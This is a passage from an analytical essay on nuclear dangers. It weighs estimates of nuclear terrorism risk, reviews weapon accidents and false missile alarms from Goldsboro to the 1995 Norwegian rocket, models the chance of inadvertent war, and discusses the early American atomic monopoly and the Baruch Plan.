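Islamic State, which seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, had more money and territory than al-Qaeda ever had. Even so, Bunn and colleagues found no public evidence that it made a significant nuclear effort. Belgian police found that some of its members had spent hours filming the home of a senior official at a nuclear research centre, but investigators could not confirm why. The group also reportedly spent over a year trying to buy "red mercury", a mythical substance that swindlers sell as a bomb ingredient. That may show an interest in nuclear weapons,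 but it doesn't suggest much expertise.

Buyers and sellers on the nuclear black market also have trouble finding each other. Each has to worry that the other is a swindler, a killer or a government agent. Bunn counts eighteen seizures of stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium that governments had confirmed by 2005, and none of the known cases seems to have involved a real buyer. He adds that this may be misleading, because thieves who already have a buyer may be the ones who do not get caught.

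### Khan's customers

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's work on enriching uranium, was the best-known illicit seller of nuclear technology. His network made key parts for centrifuges, the machines used for enrichment, in workshops in Malaysia, and its known customers were the governments of Iran, Libya and North Korea. A terrorist group would have had little use for centrifuges, his main product, because they are valuable only to a customer who can build and run an enrichment plant, which in practice means a state.

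North Korea later helped Syria build a reactor that could produce plutonium. Israel destroyed the reactor in 2007. Allison sees the sale as evidence that North Korea might sell to anyone. President Bush had publicly warned North Korea against such transfers, yet in 2008 he removed it from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. Allison's worry is reasonable, but this buyer was also a government, and it was buying a reactor, not a weapon. These sales increased the number of states that might one day have the bomb, which is a different danger from terrorists having it.

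### Loose weapons after the Soviet collapse

Terrorists probably had their best chance to get a nuclear weapon when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. About 22,000 short-range nuclear weapons were scattered across fourteen of the fifteen new states, and 3,200 long-range ones were in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Dick Cheney, then the American defence secretary, said that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 per cent of their weapons, as many as 250 could go missing. In *Beyond Crises*, Bunn describes how soldiers dug a trench across a runway with cannon fire to scare off a crowd, so that they could fly nuclear weapons out before armed gangs arrived.

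Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to fund the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme (Nunn–Lugar), which helped the new states secure or dismantle the Soviet nuclear weapons they had inherited. Russia took back all the short-range weapons, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the long-range ones. Twenty-five years later, according to Allison, nobody had found a loose weapon.

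Fissile material was harder to secure than finished weapons. Thieves took kilograms of it in several cases, and a Russian military prosecutor who investigated one theft concluded that "potatoes were guarded better". Later programmes improved security and removed material, and the number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 52 in 1991 to 24 in 2016. Ukraine gave up its last stocks, enough for about fifteen bombs, by 2012. Two years later Russia seized Crimea, where some of that material had been stored, and government authority collapsed in parts of eastern Ukraine.

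### Three estimates

In a 2004 book also called *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison wrote that terrorists would "more likely than not" explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world within a decade, unless governments did much more to prevent it. He bet sceptical colleagues $51 against their $49 that it would happen before the end of 2014. He lost, and said he was happy to. At the end of 2017, after reviewing what had changed, he put the chance of an attack before the end of 2024 at "51 percent or higher". That deadline has also passed without a nuclear attack by terrorists.

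Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, assumed that two groups were capable and interested, and that each had a 30 per cent chance of making a serious attempt in any year, which gives an average of 0.6 attempts a year. A group could make an attempt in four ways.

| Route to a weapon or its material | Chance that the group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
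| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a government | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.20, the chance that an attempt obtains a weapon or the material for one. Bunn then assumed a 40 per cent chance that the group could turn what it obtained into a working bomb and a 70 per cent chance that it could deliver and explode it. The chance that an attempt ends in an explosion is therefore 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056. With 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of an attack is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or about 3.4 per cent a year and 29 per cent over ten years. The ten-year figure happens to match the average answer in Senator Lugar's 2005 poll of security experts.

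Bunn presented these numbers as one plausible example and invited readers to substitute their own. His estimate of how often groups try is open to question. He knew of only three to six attempts in the previous fifteen years, from which he calculated that each group had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of trying in a given year. He used 30 per cent to allow for undetected attempts. With 10 to 20 per cent, his model gives a roughly 11 to 21 per cent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack per decade.

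Mueller listed twenty things that would all have to go right. The group would have to find a poorly guarded source, corrupt insiders, get the material across borders, assemble a skilled team, avoid every leak, and so on until the bomb exploded. He gave the terrorists an even chance at each step, which he thought far too generous. Multiplying twenty halves gives

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million. With a one-in-three chance at each step, the result is 1 in 3,486,784,401. Even a hundred separate attempts at the more generous odds would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an attack.

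The result depends heavily on the chance of success assigned to each step. If it were 90 per cent, a group would complete all twenty steps about 12 per cent of the time. Bunn's 5.6 per cent corresponds to a chance of about 87 per cent at each step. The two men therefore disagree about whether a determined group would usually get past each obstacle or would fail at each one at least half the time, and nobody has good data on that.

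Multiplying the probabilities is also valid only if the steps are independent. Mueller tried to choose steps that were, and he allowed that some connections might remain. But a group that is good at recruiting is probably good at keeping secrets too. Suppose 99 groups in 100 have an even chance of completing each step, and one exceptional group has a 90 per cent chance. An attempt by a randomly chosen group then has about a 1 in 800 chance of succeeding, over a thousand times Mueller's figure, and nearly all of that chance comes from the exceptional group. Mueller argued that connections between steps would not change his basic conclusion, and an attempt with a 1 in 800 chance would still probably fail. But the example shows why estimates of one in millions or billions deserve little confidence.

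In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs (2017) complain that published estimates differ by up to a factor of a billion. Part of that gap arises because Allison's 51 per cent is for a decade and Mueller's figures are for a single attempt. But even with six attempts a decade, as Bunn assumed, Allison's estimate is more than a hundred million times the one implied by Mueller's lower figure. Downes and Hobbs conclude that any number for this risk is misleading, because there are no past attacks to calibrate it against. They also object that the models fix the chance of each step in advance, whereas terrorists adapt to new defences. Both criticisms are fair, but the estimates can still be compared, because twenty years without an attack are more likely on some of them than on others.

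### Scoring the forecasts

If the chance of an attack is 51 per cent per decade, the chance of two decades without one is 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24. If it is 5 per cent per decade, a figure chosen here for comparison, that chance is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Two decades without an attack are therefore about 3.8 times as likely at the lower rate.

| Estimate | Chance of an attack per decade | Chance of two decades without one |
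|---|---|---|
| Allison | 51% | 24% |
| Bunn, main example | 29% | 50% |
| Low rate, for comparison | 5% | 90% |
| Mueller, even odds at each step, six attempts a decade | 0.0006% | over 99.99% |

Someone who first thought 51 per cent and 5 per cent equally plausible should now put about 79 per cent on the lower figure. Someone who first thought Allison's 51 per cent nine times as likely as 5 per cent should still prefer it, by about 2.4 to 1. Bunn's example fits the record better than Allison's, since his numbers gave two decades without an attack about an even chance. The record is almost no help in judging whether 5 per cent is too high, and it doesn't confirm Mueller's one in a million, because two decades without an attack are nearly as likely at either figure.

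Allison replied to critics of his 2004 forecast that a coin with a 51 per cent chance of heads will often land tails, and will land tails twice in a row about one time in four. He thought it would take a lifetime of decades without an attack to show that he was wrong. He is right that one such decade proves little, since it is only about 1.9 times as likely if the chance of an attack is 5 per cent per decade as if it is 51 per cent. But the evidence accumulates, and five such decades in a row would be about 27 times as likely at the lower rate.

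He also argued that prevention may have changed the odds. This is a good defence of the 2004 forecast, which explicitly assumed no significant new prevention. Governments then did a great deal to prevent an attack, so it is unfair to count the forecast as a simple failure. The later forecast is harder to defend, because Allison had already weighed the attacks on al-Qaeda and the removal of nuclear material against North Korea's growing arsenal and the collapse of US-Russian nuclear security cooperation after 2014. He had also already seen three quiet years of the decade he was forecasting. For the remaining seven years, 51 per cent implies a risk of almost 10 per cent a year, compared with about 7 per cent a year for the earlier forecast. If only the later forecast counts, the record favours the 5 per cent rate over Allison's forecast by only about 2 to 1.

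Allison has said it matters little whether the chance of an attack is 51 or 15 per cent. In *A Response to the Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (2009), he replied to Mueller that risk is likelihood multiplied by consequences, and that the consequences would be catastrophic. Bunn, who put the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, calculated that even a 1 per cent chance per decade would mean an expected loss of $40 billion. That is a strong argument for spending money on guards and locks, but it doesn't show where terrorism ranks among nuclear dangers, because the ranking depends on the likelihood that Allison sets aside.

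### The technology or the policy?

Terrorism may have ranked low because fissile material is so hard to make, or because governments worked to keep it away from terrorists. In the second case, the ranking could change if governments stopped.

The argument for crediting policy is that terrorists could otherwise have obtained the material. Thieves stole some of it in the 1990s, and without the removal programmes there would have been enough in Ukraine for several bombs when fighting began there. Bunn assumed that better protection would halve the success rate of thefts, make black-market purchases 40 per cent less likely to succeed and discourage a fifth of attempts. In his model, this cuts the chance of an attack from 29 to 14 per cent per decade.

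But on those numbers, a decade without an attack is weak evidence about policy. Bunn's model gives a 71 per cent chance of no attack without the extra protection and 86 per cent with it, so no attack was the likelier outcome either way. Policy against nuclear theft also cannot explain why so few groups tried to get a nuclear weapon, since terrorists left some easy targets alone. When Bunn wrote, in 2006, some research reactors that used highly enriched uranium had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence. Yet he found no confirmed case of terrorists attacking a nuclear site from outside with the clear aim of stealing weapons or material, and he called this a puzzle. He also thought there was a reasonably strong case that no capable group had wanted a nuclear weapon before the late 1980s.

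The 1990s are the hardest period to explain by policy alone. Soviet stocks were badly guarded, and Aum was looking for a seller, yet no terrorist group is known to have obtained the material for a bomb. One decade is weak evidence, but it suggests the risk was not very high even before most of the security improvements.

Terrorism therefore probably ranked low largely because of the technology and the shortage of capable groups, with policy reducing a risk that was already fairly low. The policy also depended on the technology. Bunn notes that governments know where their material is until it is stolen, after which it could be anywhere. Guarding it at the source was practical because only a limited number of sites held any, which would not have been the case if ordinary workshops had been able to make fissile material.

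## How dangerous were nuclear accidents and false alarms?

Governments kept their bombs away from terrorists but still made mistakes with them. People often treat three different kinds of mistake as one. A weapon can crash, burn or fall, its designers can misjudge what it will do, and a warning system can report an attack that isn't happening. Only a false warning can lead directly to war, so it matters most for the ranking.

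### Crashes and fires

The United States stored the fissile material for its early nuclear weapons separately from the explosives, so a crash could not set off a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s it introduced weapons with the fissile material sealed inside, which could be readied faster but were riskier to carry. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, kept some bombers flying with these weapons aboard, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground.

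One of these aircraft, a B-52, broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, on 24 January 1961. Three of its crew died, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. Either could have exploded with about 260 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). The crew had left both bombs set to "safe", but the break-up itself carried out several of the steps that arm a bomb. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes what investigators found:

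- On the first bomb, the break-up pulled out the safety pins and started the generator. The parachute opened and the bomb landed almost intact. The arming switch stayed at "safe", which prevented an explosion.
- The second bomb fell without a working parachute, so its timer never switched on the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its arming switch to "armed", but also broke the switch's contacts.

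The switch on the first bomb worked as designed, but switches of the same type had failed in other incidents. Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe (Vermont Public, *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself*, 2013).

Two later crashes spread plutonium. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares in Spain, killing seven airmen. The conventional explosives in two of the B-52's four bombs went off on the ground and scattered plutonium over farmland. Another bomb lay on the seabed for 80 days before the US Navy recovered it. In January 1968 a cabin fire forced the crew of another B-52 to bail out near Thule in Greenland, and one man died. The explosives in all four bombs detonated when the plane hit the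 sea ice. The Strategic Air Command stopped its armed flights soon afterwards.

In September 1980, a technician working on a Titan II missile at Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket down the silo, where it pierced a fuel tank. Hours later the leaking fuel exploded, killing one airman and injuring 21 people. The blast threw the nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead caused no nuclear explosion and leaked no radioactive material.

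These four accidents killed twelve people at the time, all of them servicemen. Some workers who cleaned up at Palomares and Thule later blamed their illnesses on plutonium, a link that is hard to prove or rule out.

### What engineers did about it

A nuclear bomb must squeeze its core evenly, so its explosives have to go off at many points almost at once. If a crash or a bullet sets them off, it usually does so at one point. A weapon is "one-point safe" if such a detonation gives practically no nuclear yield. The American standard, from 1968, is a chance of at most one in a million that the nuclear yield exceeds four pounds of TNT. The explosives of six bombs went off at Palomares and Thule with no nuclear yield, which suggests that the principle worked.

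One-point safety would not have helped at Goldsboro, where the danger was that the bomb's own firing system would set off the explosives in the intended way. To prevent this, later weapons have a "strong link" that blocks electrical power from the detonators unless it receives a particular signal, and a "weak link" designed to fail early in a fire and disable the firing system.

A review in the late 1960s called for an annual chance of accidental detonation no greater than one in a million across an arsenal of at least ten thousand weapons. But in the mid-1970s Sandia's experts could not calculate the probability of a detonation in some kinds of accident, so nobody knew whether the arsenal met the target. The experts identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. Senior officials mostly preferred to study the problem and improve safety gradually, arguing that no accidental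 detonation had happened yet. That was a weak argument, because very little had prevented one at Goldsboro.

Permissive action links are coded locks that prevent anyone without the code from arming a weapon. In 1962 Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe, where allied troops had access to many of them. The locks can stop a thief or a rogue officer, but they don't protect against a president who has been wrongly told that missiles are on their way.

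### Errors about the weapon itself

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The explosion might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing heat that would make more of them fuse, until the reaction spread around the world. For the reaction to spread, fusion would have to heat the surrounding air faster than the hot gas lost energy. Hans Bethe calculated that it would not, mainly because the gas would radiate its energy away. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller reached the same conclusion for any temperature, but still recommended further work.

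Before the first nuclear test, Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Los Alamos, was asked to check a calculation of whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. He later recalled that the arithmetic seemed right, but that he could not vouch for the formulas for how readily oxygen and nitrogen nuclei react, because nobody could do experiments at the energies involved. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said that he would have stopped the work if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

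Physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954 to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, which fed the fusion. Fallout gave people on nearby atolls radiation sickness and reached a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, one of whom died that September.

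Good physicists overlooked an important reaction in Bravo, which is a reason to take Hamming's worry seriously. But the danger of a planet-wide mistake was largely confined to the first tests, which then provided the missing evidence, while the risk of war recurred every year.

### False warnings

On 9 November 1979, screens at four command centres, including the American-Canadian warning centre NORAD (North American Aerospace Defense Command), showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on heightened alert. At least ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Software that simulated an attack had got into the live system. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that NORAD's commander later admitted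 that nobody could reproduce the failure.

Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning and told that 250 missiles were coming. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when a third call told him that the other warning systems had detected nothing. Accounts differ on the details. Kimball (2019) places the call in June 1980. A later posting by the National Security Archive gives the number of missiles on the screens in November 1979 as 1,400 and adds that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which would mean that the error misled people as well as computers.

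The next failure was smaller and took longer to clear up. NORAD's computers constantly sent messages to the other command centres to test the lines, normally reporting zero missiles. Early on 3 June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Officers could also see data directly from satellites and radars, which showed no attack, but the Pentagon's duty officer still called a conference and then raised it to a higher level of alert. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes. Engineers put the computers back into the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the error recurred and the bomber crews started their engines again.

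Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter to expect further false alerts, but said that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. The June alerts only partly support his claim, because people did stop the process but took half an hour to reject a number that their own sensors contradicted.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had less information. On the night of 26 September 1983 he commanded the bunker that checked warnings from a new satellite system, which reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's sensors. Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches,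 according to Physics Today. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. (Whether an obedient machine in his chair would have doubted the satellites is a question for the comparison with AI.)

The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war probably overstates his part. At least three levels of command above him would have assessed the alarm. The Soviet Union also planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, and in the early 1980s it was only beginning to prepare to launch sooner. At most, the alarm would probably have led the General Staff to send a preliminary command, and the missiles would have stayed in their silos unless nuclear explosions occurred on Soviet soil. Petrov's decision was still brave, because he did not know how his superiors would react.

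Experts disagree even more about the Norwegian rocket of 25 January 1995. Scientists studying the northern lights launched it from an island off Norway's coast, and Russian radar operators saw something that looked like an American Trident missile. Wright (2015), in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, explains that the radar could measure the speed and position of the rocket's stages but not their size, and the speed and position happened to match a Trident's. The rocket's path was also consistent with a warhead meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently did not reach the radar operators. The Russians realised within about ten minutes that there was no attack.

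President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. A former CIA official, Peter Pry, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin at all and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later. He rated the danger 3 out of 10, according to Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020). Podvig seems more likely to be right, since Russia did not plan to respond to a single missile with a nuclear attack.

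### Estimating the risk of inadvertent war

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tried to use this record to estimate the probability of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They considered only wars that start with a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would produce a failure, and assumed that false alarms occur at random at a constant average rate.

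In one model, a false alarm in a calm period leads to a launch only if it is serious enough for a "threat assessment conference", commanders pass it to the president, and the president orders the launch. American records for 1977–83 show either none or two of these conferences each year, an average of 0.86. The model assumes the same rate for Russia, for a total of about 1.7 a year. There is almost no data on the other two steps. For an event that has never happened in *n* opportunities, the model starts by treating all probabilities as equally likely, which gives an average estimate of 1/(*n* + 2).

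Average values give a simplified version of the calculation. Over the 37 years the model covers, the two countries would have had about 63 such conferences, or 1.7 a year. If none reached a president as a warning of attack, the next one has an estimated 1/65 chance of doing so. Barrett and colleagues counted one opportunity for a president to decide to launch, the Norwegian rocket, which makes the estimated chance of that decision 1/3. The annual risk is then 1.7 × 1/65 × 1/3, or about 0.9 per cent.

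The 1/3 comes almost entirely from the formula, since the only evidence is one case in which nobody launched. If leaders would launch on one such warning in a hundred, the annual risk in calm periods would be about 0.03 per cent. The formula also gives a higher chance of a launch if the incident was less dangerous. If Podvig is right that the alarm never reached Yeltsin, there were no opportunities to launch, and the estimated chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

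The model assumes that, in a crisis, an alarm from a single type of sensor could be enough if operators cannot explain it in time. The chance that an alarm is still unexplained after *w* minutes is e^(−w/y), where *y* is the average time operators take to explain an alarm, about 3.5 minutes. The results below use the model's most likely decision times.

| Apparent attack during a crisis | Time to decide | Chance that a false alarm is still unexplained |
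|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles, aimed at the United States | 20.25 minutes | 0.3% |
| Land-based missiles, aimed at Russia | 16 minutes | 1% |
| Submarine missiles, aimed at the United States | 3.25 minutes | 40% |
| Submarine missiles, aimed at Russia | about 0 minutes | about 100% |

This is why submarines near the other country's coast affect the model's estimate so much. Keeping both sides' submarines far away would cut the median estimate from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year.

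The mean estimate for all inadvertent war is 2 per cent a year, and 90 per cent of the model's results fall between 0.02 and 7 per cent. If leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the mean falls to 1 per cent, the median to 0.3 per cent and the bottom of the range to 0.001 per cent. Going 37 years without such a war rules out little of this range, because the chance of doing so is 47 per cent if the risk is 2 per cent a year, and still about 7 per cent if the risk is 7 per cent a year.

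Crises account for about half the mean risk, although they are rare in the model. They occur on average about once every 37 years and last about three weeks, so the two countries spend only about one day in 640 in a crisis. A day of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day. On these figures, roughly one crisis in three would end in inadvertent nuclear war. That seems high, and it results partly from treating every probability that a leader would launch in a crisis as equally likely.

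Barrett and colleagues think that some of their inputs are too high, but that their model leaves out many ways a war could start. They advise readers to pay more attention to the ranges and trends than to any single figure. They compare their result with the engineer Martin Hellman's estimate that deterrence has about a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, for any reason. The two estimates agree, but this adds only limited support because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman.

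### Comparing an accident with a war

The same formula gives a rough chance of accidental detonation. The Pentagon has listed 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. The formula gives a 1/34 chance of an explosion in the next accident, which at about one accident a year is about 3 per cent a year. Suppose that an explosion would have killed a million people, which is probably far too many for most of the places where these accidents happened, and that a war would have killed 325 million, the number that American planners in 1961 expected their own attack to kill.

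| Risk | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental detonation | 3% | 30,000 |
| Inadvertent war, median estimate | 0.9% | 2.9 million |
| Inadvertent war, bottom of the range | 0.02% | 65,000 |
| Inadvertent war, bottom of the range if only crises count | 0.001% | 3,250 |

Inadvertent war ranks as the greater danger at every estimate except the lowest, even though the assumptions tilt the comparison towards accidents. The numbers come from different decades and are very rough, but the result depends mostly on the ratio between the death tolls.

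An accident could have been far worse if a government had mistaken it for an attack. A Sandia study warned in 1959 that an accident "might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war". Under the definitions used here, the deaths in that war would count as inadvertent war, because the accident alone would not have caused them. If a bomb had exploded at Goldsboro and nobody had feared a Soviet attack, the result would have been a terrible local disaster. If a warning screen had shown British missiles approaching Washington, people would have looked for a fault, because the United States had no plan to retaliate quickly against Britain. For an accident to have the largest possible consequences, leaders had to expect a rival to attack and have weapons ready to respond within minutes.

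Terrorists could also have caused a false alarm by setting off a bomb that looked like an enemy strike. Barrett and colleagues estimated that this would mislead a government at a median rate of 0.06 per cent a year, compared with about 1 per cent for ordinary false alarms. They assumed, though, that terrorists would not deliberately attack during a crisis.

### Were such accidents to be expected?

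In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are so complex that small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly coupled that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow thought that adding safety devices could make the systems more dangerous, because each device added complexity.

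In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested this idea against the record of American nuclear forces. He compared it with a more optimistic theory, that organisations can run dangerous systems safely if they put safety first, build in backups and learn from mistakes. He had expected the optimistic theory to fit the record better, but changed his mind after studying it.

The Thule crash is one of his best examples. The bomber was watching the early-warning radar at Thule so that, if the radar's signal stopped, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. If the plane had crashed onto the base and a bomb had gone off, the explosion could have destroyed the radar and looked just like the attack the crew was watching for. Two other cases fit Perrow's argument. At Goldsboro, one event, the break-up of the aircraft, defeated several safeguards that were supposed to be independent.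 In June 1980, the false warnings came from messages that engineers had added to check the communication lines.

Sagan also argued that the organisations learned too little. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officials blamed a cheap chip or a misplaced tape rather than the design of the warning system. His criticism is a little harsh, since NORAD did change its message format and move testing to a separate computer. But those changes addressed faults that had already occurred, and Brown expected the next one to be unrelated.

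No accident or false alarm has caused a nuclear war. A defender of the armed forces can point out that some barrier held every time, as backups are meant to do. Perrow's theory doesn't say how long a catastrophe should take to arrive, so several decades without one can't refute it, which is a weakness in the theory. The record supports his claim that failures will keep occurring much better than it supports any claim that one of them was bound to cause a war.

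Coupling may explain the gap between the two. The warning systems were complex, but in peacetime they were more loosely coupled than they looked. Officers had several minutes to check the warnings on their screens against sensor data, and the Soviet Union planned to wait for explosions before retaliating. In a crisis, with submarines close to the coast, most of that slack would have disappeared. How tightly the system was coupled therefore depended much more on what each government feared and how it planned to respond than on the reliability of the chips.

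Governments could have deliberately loosened the link between warning and launch. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, argues that the United States could safely give up the option of launching its land-based missiles on warning, because even if it lost all 450, it would still have about 1,050 warheads on submarines, more than enough to deter Russia. American officials replied that taking missiles off alert could start a race to put them back on alert in a crisis. Wright answers that this would not happen if the war plans no longer included launching on warning. His argument is strong for a country with hidden submarines, but weaker for one whose enemy could destroy most of its missiles on the ground.

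## Did being first with the bomb let anyone dominate rivals or citizens?

From July 1945, when the United States tested its first atomic bomb, until the Soviet test four years later, no other country could have retaliated against an American atomic attack with atomic weapons of its own. If owning the bomb were enough to dominate other countries, the United States should have been able to do so during those years.

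The United States used the bomb against Japan. The attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of 1945, and Japan announced its surrender six days after the second attack. Historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender, because Japan was already losing the war and the Soviet Union had just attacked it. The American monopoly achieved far less against the Soviet Union.

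### A small arsenal

The American stockpile grew slowly at first, and the published figures conflict. *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, Gartner's table in a reference work of historical statistics, lists about twice as many bombs as *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe's 2021 study of early attempts to govern the bomb.

| Year | Gartner | Zaidi and Dafoe |
|---|---|---|
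| 1945 | 6 | not given |
| 1946 | 11 | not given |
| 1947 | 32 | 13 |
| 1948 | 110 | 50 |
| 1949 | 235 | more than 100 |

The lower figures are probably closer to the truth. Zaidi and Dafoe cite an inventory published in 2010, when researchers could use official numbers. The US government did not release those for 1946 to 1961 until 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). The military also had trouble assembling and delivering the bombs.

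In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the likely effects of Trojan, the war plan of the time, which called for atomic attacks on 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) estimated that the attacks could kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and temporarily cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. They were told to assume that every bomb reached its target, so these were best-case estimates for the attacker.

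Even so, they did not expect the Soviet Union to give up. They thought most Soviet citizens would resent the United States more and become more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, and would weaken only later, as it ran short of fuel. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, though they called the psychological forecasts no more than informed opinion. Those forecasts seem plausible, because the Soviet Union had just fought on through a war that killed some 27 million of its people, ten times the highest estimate of deaths from the atomic offensive.

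### The Baruch Plan

A country that alone has nuclear weapons can benefit without using them if other governments give way for fear of an attack. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, at first took a hard line with Moscow, but moved towards cooperation in late 1945 when he saw that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. In 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin, although only the United States had nuclear weapons.

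The United States also offered to give up the monopoly on certain conditions. In March 1946 a State Department committee, advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that a United Nations authority own all the world's fissile raw materials and run every nuclear activity with military uses. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so no state would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have depended more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

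Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the proposal to the United Nations, made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept. Under his version, no country could veto action against a violator, and the punishment would be "immediate, swift, and sure" and might include atomic attack. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what the Soviet Union had and then pull out after giving up very little. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He said the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of Soviet atomic research and of Soviet uranium and thorium, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

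The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy all of them within three months. Each country would have punished violations under its own laws. The United States would not agree, since only it had bombs to destroy. In December 1946 the Baruch Plan received ten votes in favour, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced too many obstacles for better diplomacy to have saved it. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. Stalin had committed to building a bomb, and forty years later Gromyko was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many officials in Washington wanted to keep the bomb because the United States had too few troops to defend Europe without it. They also expected to stay ahead for years. General Leslie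 Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. By mid-1946 both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda.

This account relies mostly on American sources, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, so its claims about Soviet motives are less certain than those about American ones. But historians generally doubt that Stalin would have accepted any form of international control, and even with its bombs, the United States could not make the Soviet Union accept one.

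### Proposals for war

Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Generals including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay argued for using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. James Forrestal, the defence secretary, wrote in 1947 that the years before any other power could attack with weapons of mass destruction "are our years of opportunity". In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum to the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed.

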